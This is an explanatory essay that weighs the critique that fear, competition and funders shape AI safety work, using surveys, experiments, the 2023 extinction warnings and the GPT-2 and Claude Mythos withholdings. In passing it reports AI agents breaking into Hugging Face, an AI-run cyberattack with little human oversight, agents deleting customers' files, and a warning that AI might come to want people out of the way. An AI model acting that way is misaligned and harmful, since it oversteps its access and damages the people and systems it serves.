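# Is AI safety work shaped by fear and market pressure? The critique and the evidence

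## What the critique claims and how it can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is research and policy work meant to prevent harm from AI systems. The harms range from everyday failures, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice, to catastrophe. Alignment is the part of this work meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Much AI safety work happens at or near frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies sell the same systems that their staff study for dangers, and they compete with one another for customers, researchers and capital. Critics say that talk of catastrophe, competition between developers and the interests of funders shape AI safety research more than the problem itself does.

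The most contested part of the field concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) argues from two premises that this risk should be taken seriously. Häggström is a mathematician who says he leans towards safety work. His first premise is that engineers can build, perhaps fairly soon, a machine far better than any human at the kinds of thinking that matter for gaining power. The second is that this machine may end up with goals unlike its makers' unless they take great care. The second premise rests on the idea that high intelligence is compatible with almost any aim, and that almost any aim gives a system reason to keep itself running and to gather resources. Häggström grants that nobody has proved this. He quotes Meredith Whittaker, an AI ethics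 scholar, who dismisses the whole scenario as a ghost story.

Häggström uses "AI safety" only for work on existential risk and puts bias, deepfakes, privacy and energy use under "AI ethics". Many people make the same distinction, but *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) points out that this narrow usage implies that discrimination by a police algorithm is not a safety matter for the people it affects. Such discrimination is clearly a safety matter in the broad sense of the term.

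Concern about existential risk spread partly through effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The movement was also an early source of AI safety funding. Its adherents often compare causes by expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by the good or harm in it. This heavily favours work to prevent extinction. If the future could hold a trillion people, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point counts as saving ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. The case for AI safety doesn't depend on this calculation, and Häggström now thinks it simpler to stress that the danger, if real, threatens people alive today.

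### Three claims in one indictment

Critics often treat several accusations as one. For instance, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), an opinion piece published in November, accuses Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of amplifying fear, tilting the industry's rules against its competitors, and having the support of think tanks and journalism projects that its early backers finance. Each charge could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

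One claim is that fear framing governs how the field defines its task and speaks in public. Fear framing means habitually presenting AI, or the purpose of AI research, mainly in terms of disasters to be prevented. AI ethics scholars and institutes make this claim, as do industry sceptics such as Andrew Ng, who helped start Google Brain, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. The most developed version comes from Müller and Spielkamp at AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit. Their *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* attacks the expected-value arithmetic on the grounds that nobody has observed many superintelligences and counted the bad ones, so the probabilities are personal judgements, however precise they look. Harms to dignity or rights are left out of the comparison because they are hard to quantify. Müller and Spielkamp add that rights violations could weaken democracy,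 which could make international coordination fail and end in collapse. They consider this as plausible as collapse from misaligned AI, but say it gets far less attention because it is harder to model. They concede that showing how common this bias is would take empirical work. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute in New York, says that when industry leaders write public letters about AI risk, they are "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation".

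Another claim is that market pressure from rivals, customers, investors and the need for revenue determines what developers do, whatever their safety staff recommend. Safety advocates such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly, hold this view and conclude that the companies are too lax. Many insiders agree about the pressure. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which described each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. People seldom sign a public statement that their own employer cannot easily do the prudent thing, so the letter is stronger evidence than the same statement from a rival would be.

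The remaining claim is that funders decide what gets studied. Müller and Spielkamp say this about philanthropies close to effective altruism. Political critics focus on ownership. *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 opinion piece in the conservative outlet Townhall, argues that investors in Anthropic also fund the groups that demand regulation of the company. David Sacks, a venture investor and formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, is the best-known of these political critics and doubts the independence of outside evaluators on the same grounds.

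Each claim implies a different pattern. If fear framing governs the field, published research should lean towards extinction scenarios even where other failures are better documented. If competition drives safety work, companies should weaken their safety promises and spend less time testing when a rival moves ahead. If funders set the topics, a change in a large donor's priorities should change what researchers study a few years later.

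### Where the critics contradict one another

These critics disagree about the size of the danger, so they cannot all be fully right. LeCun has no concerns about human extinction, according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). Ng calls such fears "much more science fiction than science", though he accepts that AI brings real risks in cybersecurity. Sacks takes a position between them and the safety advocates. In May 2025 he called loss of control and widespread job loss legitimate worries but complained that Anthropic had hyped them beyond the evidence, according to Freedom Bunker's admiring *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Kokotajlo thinks the companies take too little care over a danger that LeCun thinks is imaginary. The complaint that the danger is exaggerated is in tension with the complaint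 that it is neglected, though a developer could conceivably deserve both by overstating a risk in its publicity and spending too little on it in its engineering.

They also disagree about whether competition encourages or discourages safety. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta says that competition and legal liability already give developers enough reason to build safe systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. Sacks argued in September 2026 that customers punish models that behave unpredictably, so a company that trades some power for reliability is just doing good business. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints his post. The employees' letter describes pressure in the opposite direction. Each side is probably partly right. Customers notice when an AI agent deletes their files, so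 a developer that fixes this gains sales. But customers can't notice a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, so a developer that spends six months reducing it gains nothing visible and may lose its lead.

Critics contradict each other most sharply over regulation. The AI Now Institute quotes an editorial in *Nature* saying that doomsday talk helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulating them. Sacks and LeCun say that it helps one firm by bringing on regulation that would burden smaller competitors, a charge of regulatory capture. Bristow and colleagues list both effects among the ways talk of existential risk benefits companies, and both may occur, in different countries or over different laws. But a critic who treats a company's support for a law and its opposition to the same law as equal proof of self-interest is making a claim that evidence couldn't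 refute.

All this makes it hard to sort the dispute into two camps. Häggström considers three groups: people in AI ethics, people in AI safety, and accelerationists, who think excessive caution is the main threat. He finds that observers have proposed every possible alliance of two groups against the third. At a public debate in June 2023, LeCun, whom Häggström counts as an accelerationist, argued alongside the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell that AI poses no existential risk. Häggström himself favors an alliance between ethics and safety. The scholar Émile Torres groups safety researchers with accelerationists, arguing that both grew out of the same futurist movements and would race ahead once they thought alignment was solved.

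### Intent, selection and effect

Critics who say self-interest shapes AI safety may mean different things. The crudest version of the claim is that people warn about AI in order to profit. Steve Eisman, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, told CNBC that AI companies have no lasting advantage over competitors and are "trying to manufacture a crisis that will create regulation". On this view, the people who issue the warnings do not believe them or do not care whether they are true.

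Selection can bias a field without anyone being dishonest. If a hundred researchers sincerely hold different views about AI, and donors and companies hire, fund and promote only the ten whose views suit them, the field will lean toward those views. Ng describes a related process within a single career in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in his newsletter, The Batch: someone makes a mild statement about danger, receives attention and praise, makes a stronger one, and then feels bound to stay consistent with it.

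A warning can have the effect of helping firms, regardless of who issues it or why. Bristow and colleagues say that talk of existential risk makes a product sound powerful, attracts recruits who want important work, encourages investors and draws attention away from copyright or surveillance. They conclude that well-meaning academics can unintentionally promote corporate interests.

LeCun has moved among these versions over the years. In June 2024 he blamed the influence of the most alarmed activists on "wealthy-yet-terrified donors", in remarks collected in The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*. This is a selection explanation, since it treats the donors' fear as sincere. A year later he said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who warns about advanced AI while building it, either was dishonest or had a superiority complex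 and was deluded about the technology (The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*). In April 2026 he attributed Anthropic's decision to withhold a model to self-delusion, in a comment quoted by Business Today (2026). By November he was alleging a plan in which Amodei had hyped the dangers ever since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 text generator, so that open models would become illegal and he would stay in control. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) sets that post beside Amodei's July 2026 statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

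LeCun's two explanations of Amodei also omit a third. A person may believe that advanced AI is dangerous, that rivals will build it regardless, and that it is better to have a careful developer at the front than a careless one. That belief follows from the competition claim, and though it might be mistaken or self-serving, it is neither a lie nor a delusion about the technology.

Each version of the critique needs different evidence. If the version about intent is true, what executives write privately should differ from what they tell the public. Evidence of selection would come from who gets grants and jobs, and who leaves. Effects show up in valuations, hiring and legislation, and would remain even if every executive were sincere.

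### Why a motive does not settle whether a warning is true

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, answer the charge of fear-mongering in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the book's companion website, If Anyone Builds It. They are willing to believe that AI executives exploit talk of danger, but they argue that this has no bearing on how smart machines would behave. A danger may be real whether or not it is profitable to discuss. Ng disagrees with them about nearly everything else but takes a similar position here. After listing the incentives for alarm, he adds that any particular person's motives are hard to guess and that he would rather argue about policies on their merits.

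A speaker's motive affects how much weight their word deserves. A listener might put the chance of some AI danger at 10%, then raise it to 20% because a company with inside knowledge warns of it. If she then learns that the company would have issued the same warning whether or not the danger existed, the warning is no longer evidence, and she should return to 10%. She has no reason to go below 10%, because she has learned something about the company and nothing new about AI. Sceptics make this mistake when they conclude that there is no danger because the company is selling something. Sincerity does not make a bad argument good either, since people have sincerely predicted the end of the world many times and been wrong.

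Trust matters less when a speaker offers evidence that others can check. If a company publishes an experiment and others repeat it with the same result, readers can judge the result without considering the company's reasons for publishing.

### Four tests

Four questions help in particular cases. Each has a weakness, and each applies to the critics as well as to the people they criticise.

One test is whether the belief came before the interest, since someone who held a view before it could pay is less likely to have adopted it for the money. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they warned against building smarter-than-human AI years before today's companies existed, and that they advised Sam Altman and Elon Musk against starting OpenAI. They also say that in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence,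 but that he left this threat out of his 2023 testimony to Congress and listed privacy, disinformation and similar concerns. That omission fits poorly with the theory that he uses the threat of extinction to sell AI. An early belief can still serve a later interest, and the test does little to rule out selection, in which people are chosen because they already believed. Ng also does reasonably well on this test. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, notes that Ng told a US Senate forum in 2023 what he was saying in 2026. By 2023, however, he had long worked in the industry.

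One test is whether a company gave up money, time or position for the sake of safety. Giving up a product is harder to imitate than publicity, so it gives outsiders better evidence of the company's motives. But it is hard to establish that a company really gave something up. Sacks argues that a slower, more reliable approach became the profitable one after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. If he is right, a slowdown after the break-in is weak evidence that a company acted out of conscience.

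One test is whether outsiders confirmed the claim. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and LeCun accused companies like it of using questionable studies to frighten people into regulation, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Independent investigation can settle such a dispute, but examining motives can't. That test depends on who counts as independent, and Sacks says that METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, is too entangled with Anthropic's investors and staff to qualify.

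Some people who did not stand to gain from an AI developer's share price have given similar warnings. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023, still warns that AI systems might come to want people out of the way without any human villain involved. Lina Khan put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 15% in 2023, when she ran the Federal Trade Commission, an agency whose job includes restraining large companies. But money is only one kind of stake. Ng's point about attention also applies to retired professors, and Yudkowsky's research institute, which had no product to sell, depended on donations from people who shared its fears. Khan had no stake, but she also had no particular expertise in machine learning.

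The most vocal sceptics do poorly on this last question because they have commercial interests of their own. LeCun worked for Meta when it was releasing open models, and now has his own AI company. Nvidia, which accused Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture in a statement to Fortune (2025), sells the chips on which developers train their models. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, reportedly wrote in a memo that Anthropic's message was "built on fear", and her job is to win customers from Anthropic. By the reasoning above, these interests don't make the sceptics wrong.

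### What one observation is worth

Most of the evidence in this dispute is weak, and it helps to see how weak in numbers. Suppose a company publishes an alarming report about its own model a few weeks before it raises money. Call the two explanations marketing and sincerity, and start with even odds, 50% each. A company engaged in marketing would very likely do such a thing, say with 80% probability. A sincere company might well do it too, say with 60% probability, because it feels bound to disclose what it finds, and because frontier developers are raising money so much of the time that nearly any report falls shortly before a funding round. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

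$$P(\text{marketing} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.40}{0.70} \approx 57\%.$$

The suspicious timing has raised the probability of the marketing explanation from 50% to 57%. Someone who began at 80% would end at 84%, and someone who began at 20% would end at 25%, so they would still disagree almost as much as before.

The result depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, here 80 to 60, or 4 to 3. Critics tend to argue for the 80% figure, for a cynical company, without discussing the 60% figure, for a sincere one. If a sincere company would publish such a report only 20% of the time, the same observation would raise the probability of the marketing explanation from 50% to 80%. How a sincere company would behave therefore deserves at least as much argument as how a cynical one would.

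Weak observations can add up. Eight of them at 4 to 3 would take the marketing explanation from 50% to about 91%, provided that they are independent. Eight alarming announcements from one communications department are not independent, and may be worth little more than one. A costly action can undo the effect quickly. Suppose the same company then gives up a profitable release for safety reasons, and that a marketing-minded company would do this 10% of the time and a sincere one 40%. The marketing explanation falls from 57% to 25%. (All these likelihoods are invented for the illustration, and the ones for real cases are open to dispute.)

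The calculation also treats marketing and sincerity as mutually exclusive, though they often aren't. A company can believe its own warning and still have its press office time the release. Nor does the calculation show whether the warning is true, since the model is equally dangerous whether the result is 57% or 25%.

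## The 2023 extinction warnings and the charge that they distract

Two short documents brought the idea that AI might end humanity into ordinary politics in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The first was an open letter dated 22 March, published by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as losing control of civilisation. They asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. No frontier developer paused its training as the signatories had asked.

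On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as comparable risks. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a longer letter. The organisers explained that people still found it hard to speak up about extreme risks. People who disagreed about policy could all sign a sentence that proposed no programme.

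### Who signed

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the May statement. So did Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, two other senior figures at OpenAI, and Bill Gates, whose old company Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. Press coverage concentrated on these names, and commentators soon suggested that the statement was public relations or an attempt at regulatory capture. But more than 100 professors of AI also signed, including Hinton, who had just left Google, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun. A wish to sell AI might explain Sam Altman's signature, but it can't explain those of people who had nothing to do with the industry, such as the astronomer Martin Rees, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the security expert Bruce Schneier, and Angela Kane, formerly the United Nations' senior disarmament official.

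Bengio also signed the March letter, but the three chief executives did not. Their signatures in May are only weak evidence of sincerity, because the May statement required nothing of them, while the March letter called for a six-month pause. Their absence in March doesn't prove much either, since someone may want an agreed pause and still think an open letter is a poor way to get one.

Elon Musk did sign the March letter, and his interests were mixed. He had been a large donor to the Future of Life Institute, and that month he registered X.AI to build its own models. X.AI had nothing to pause, and a six-month halt at OpenAI would have given it time to catch up.

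### The distraction argument, step by step

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors objected to the March letter within days. The letter cited their own paper on the harms of language models, but they thought it dwelt on hypothetical dangers and passed over harms already under way. The journal *Nature* took the same line that June, in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, quotes: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

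1. The public, the press, legislators and funders have only so much attention to give to AI.
2. Talk of extinction takes up a share of it.
3. Without that talk, the share would have gone to harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions, surveillance and deepfakes.
4. AI companies gain from the shift, because a remote danger demands less of them than a lawsuit over a current product, and because it makes the product sound powerful.

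The charge of distraction is empirical, and part of it is easy to grant. Attention is limited on any given day, but it is less clearly limited over a year, because the total can grow. Suppose, with invented figures, that a newspaper runs ten stories a week about AI, all on present harms, and that after ChatGPT it runs forty, with thirty on present harms and ten on extinction. The share on present harms has fallen from 100% to 75%, but the number of those stories has tripled. A critic could cite the smaller share and a defender the larger number, but both would still need to show what the newspaper would have printed if ChatGPT had appeared and nobody had mentioned extinction.

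*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, examines this weakness. It asks whether each supposed effect of extinction talk occurs, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would draw anyone away from present harms. Critics say, for instance, that the warnings fed hype and investment. The simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then alarmed people. Even if the warnings did bring in money, that wouldn't mean anyone neglected discrimination as a result. The paper also notes that companies' recent communications show strong concern about immediate harms, since those are the ones that damage a brand.

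Whether companies gain from the extinction warnings is a separate question from whether the warnings distract the public. A developer could attract recruits by talking about extinction without changing public concern about bias.

Anyone who calls the warnings a distraction also assumes that other issues deserved the attention more. That is a value judgement, which measurements of attention cannot settle. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% could accept every claim above about the press and legislators and reply that the shift was overdue. The argument will therefore persuade mainly people who already think the danger is small or remote.

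### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

The best direct evidence on the third step concerns ordinary readers. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They used samples balanced for gender and political ideology, and registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies.

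One group of participants read five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be consistent across groups. All participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits, judging whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant it would be.

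The extinction headlines raised people's estimate of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both February and June, though the effect was less certain on the ten-point scale also used in June. If the distraction hypothesis is right, the same headlines should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi report seven estimates of that effect.

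| Judgement about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
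| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers by custom take values below 0.05 seriously. The adjustment accounts for testing 69 hypotheses, since three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance even if there were no real effects.

Six of the seven estimates run opposite to what the distraction hypothesis predicts, though only one of those six is statistically significant. The exception is the May result on impact, which is the largest estimate in the table and narrowly misses the conventional threshold for significance. The larger June study did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a more careful claim than their title makes. They also found that participants thought immediate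 harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

A limitation of the design is that ratings don't force participants to choose between risks. A participant can give both deepfakes and extinction nine out of ten, whereas the distraction argument depends on attention being limited. Participants in the first two studies also ranked outcomes, which does force a choice, but the article tests the distraction hypothesis on the ratings. Reading five headlines in one sitting also can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage.

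Some readers have overstated the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats it as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The data support the more modest claim Hoes made in the University of Zurich's announcement, that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

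### Legislators, editors and research money

Hoes and Gilardi measured how a published headline affected readers, but they could not measure which other story the editor dropped to make room for it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can push documented social, economic and environmental harms out of view. The experimental results are compatible with this argument, because the public may keep worrying about deepfakes while a ministry moves its few AI specialists onto biological weapons risks.

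Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared the May statement and wrote that his government was looking at it very carefully. That November he hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The extinction warnings clearly had attention at the top of the British government, but it is much harder to tell whether they displaced other issues from its agenda.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that the House of Lords later judged apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material and disinformation. This shows that some legislators took the risk of distraction seriously, but not that anyone had been distracted. The article also questions whether either side of the British debate speaks for poorer countries, and points to Kenya, where misinformation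 campaigns did damage before today's language models existed.

A proper test of the distraction charge would compare the number of hearings, regulators' staff and newspaper articles devoted to present harms before and after the spring of 2023. But ChatGPT had raised interest in everything to do with AI a few months earlier. To separate its effect from that of the warnings, a researcher would need places that got the product without the warnings, and few such places exist. Research money is easier to follow because many funders publish their grants. However, a grant for work on extinction diverts money from work on bias only if the donor would otherwise have funded work on bias, and a donor who came to AI out of fear of extinction might instead have given the money to another cause, such as malaria prevention.

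### What AI researchers believe

The commercial explanation of the warnings would be much stronger if the only people who believed them had AI to sell. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers on the question four times since 2016. The latest survey took place in December 2024 but was not published until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (a 10% response rate) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

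In the question of most interest, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, pulled up by a minority of very high answers. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 answers were 10% or higher and 26% were 25% or higher. The question also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power, so these figures are not estimates of extinction alone.

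People who fear AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, considered the possible effect in a comment on the 2023 round, posted under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the rest, he estimated, a reported 40% giving at least a 10% chance would really be about 20%. The same assumption would greatly reduce the 2024 figure of 51%, but about 26% of researchers would still give at least a 10% chance.

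A bias that strong seems unlikely. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that the group paid respondents, and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5% in 2023, the same as the whole group. They had no strong reason to seek out the survey. But if people who have hardly considered the matter give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may depend little on expertise.

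Organisers of a public event at Harvard on AI existential risk asked their audience almost the same question beforehand. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among researchers in 2023. People interested enough in the danger to attend such an event can evidently give quite different answers from researchers in the field.

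Wording is a bigger problem than self-selection. Respondents to the 2024 survey gave a combined estimate of 2042 for the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together, yet they are 56 years apart. Answers to the extinction question varied less, with medians of 5% or 10% for every version asked in 2023. Even so, people whose forecasts move by half a century with the phrasing probably don't have a settled estimate of the probability of extinction.

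Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the 2023 survey framed its extinction question. Grace replies that half of the respondents were asked about misinformation, inequality and authoritarian rule before they were asked about extinction. She also acknowledges that the numbers are rough guesses, not reliable forecasts.

The rise between the two rounds may also overstate the change in opinion. The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but answers cluster on round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. The mean rose by only about two points. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, so some of the change may come from differences in who replied.

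Other answers in the 2024 survey are more directly relevant to the distraction charge. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% of respondents saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI-assisted false information, 77% in large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% in powerful AI with badly set goals. Although the median respondent saw a 10% chance of an outcome like extinction, concern about false information such as deepfakes was more widespread. Similarly, in another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The 2024 respondents were also not united behind the pause letter. When asked which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 34% chose slower than the current pace and 34% chose faster.

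The survey does show that concern about extinction isn't confined to the companies. Portfolio adds that the companies' researchers are probably underrepresented, because frontier developers now publish less in the venues AI Impacts used to compile its list.

### What the founders said before they had companies

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, relies on the same survey in an October 2026 essay on his site, Astral Codex Ten. He calls the theories that AI companies spread fear for profit "clearly false". Alexander is not neutral, since he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI catastrophe, with Daniel Kokotajlo. He also argues that Amodei, Altman and Musk were giving the same warnings before they had AI companies. The early statements he cites hold up fairly well, though better for some of the three men than for others.

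Alexander cites a 62-page record of a discussion between Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, dated 27 October 2013, when Amodei did not work in the technology industry. Someone who discusses how to prevent an AI disaster at that length takes the idea seriously, though joining a debate is weaker evidence of a person's conclusions than signing a statement. Alexander's clearer quotations come from a July 2017 podcast in which Amodei said he hoped rival organisations could agree to cooperate on safety. OpenAI was paying Amodei's salary by then, although it had no product to sell.

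Alexander also quotes the *New Yorker* on what happened inside OpenAI that year. Page Hedley, a lawyer whom Amodei had hired to advise on policy and ethics, proposed a coalition of laboratories to avert an arms race. Hedley remembers that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to the question "How do we win?" If his memory is accurate, Amodei was promoting in private what he said in public, which counts against the theory that he is insincere. The anecdote also supports critics who blame market pressure.

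Altman's 2015 statement about the threat to humanity's existence is the most explicit. He made it in February, ten months before OpenAI's launch, and called for regulation that would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He can't have devised this to protect a company that did not exist, though emails that came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that he proposed an AI laboratory to Musk only three months later. It is also the same policy that critics now accuse him of wanting, and it leaves open who counts as good.

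Musk said in 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon" and called it our biggest existential threat. He had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it that January, and in another AI start-up, Vicarious, that spring, so Alexander is not quite right that he had no business ventures in AI at the time. Musk said then that he had invested to keep an eye on the technology, not for the return, and two small stakes hardly explain a warning that could only lower their value. He also agreed to give $10 million to AI safety after a conference in Puerto Rico, long before he could have gained from it commercially.

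The dates rule out the accusation that these men made up the danger once they had something to sell. A more careful critic can accept that and still ask why people like them came to run AI companies. In 2014 most technologists thought superintelligence was too remote to plan for, so they had little reason to found a laboratory to build it. Those who thought it was near had reason both to fear it and to want to build it first. Altman used this reasoning in his proposal to Musk, arguing that somebody would build it anyway, so it would be better if that were not Google. Early fear is therefore common among founders whether or not it is justified, and three worried founders add little to the evidence that AI is dangerous. This selection is imperfect, though, since LeCun now runs an AI company and isn't worried.

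People can also hold a belief sincerely and later use it to their advantage, or keep quiet about it when it doesn't help them. Altman signed the Statement on AI Risk two weeks after he testified to Congress without mentioning extinction. He may well have believed the same thing both times, but the 2015 blog post doesn't show why he warned of extinction in the statement and not in the testimony.

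## Models withheld as too dangerous: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos in 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 and withheld the full version for nine months. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations. Both companies said they feared misuse, and critics called both decisions publicity. Dario Amodei took part in both, first as OpenAI's research director and a co-author of the GPT-2 announcement, then as head of Anthropic. This is why LeCun says Amodei's alleged campaign of fear began with GPT-2.

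The critics' theory is that a model's danger advertises its capability. Astral Codex Ten, which rejects the theory, describes it this way: if an AI is clever enough to wipe out humanity, a buyer may conclude that it can surely handle office work. The theory fits best when customers would pay for the dangerous skill. For example, a model that can break into a bank's computers can also find the bank's weak spots before criminals do. The theory fits less well when the danger is a defect that puts buyers off, such as ignoring instructions. Mythos is dangerous because of a skill customers would pay for. GPT-2 is a near match, since a program that writes plausible fake news can also write other plausible text. If danger ever works as advertising, it should do so in these two cases.

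### GPT-2 from February to November 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work. The description of GPT-2 as too dangerous to release came from press coverage, not from OpenAI's announcement. One example was a *Wired* headline that a researcher complained about at the time in a blog post copied by Zeus News.

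Many machine-learning researchers were scornful. Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait, according to the same post. In a tweet that The Next Web reproduced, LeCun joked that every new human can also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop making babies. Others complained that OpenAI had sought journalists' views while shutting out academics. The EFF, a digital rights group, objected to hints about dangers without evidence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later recalled that people in AI policy mostly approved. They liked the attempt to set norms for publishing risky research, even if this model was not especially risky.

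In May OpenAI replaced its refusal with a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying each. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from three of the four model sizes.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
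| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

Credibility rose by 0.65 points from the second version of GPT-2 to the third, released in August, but by only 0.19 from the third to the largest. Withholding the largest version therefore protected very little once the third was public, and OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason for releasing it. In an earlier Cornell test, which OpenAI reported in August, 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples to imitate how a propagandist would work.

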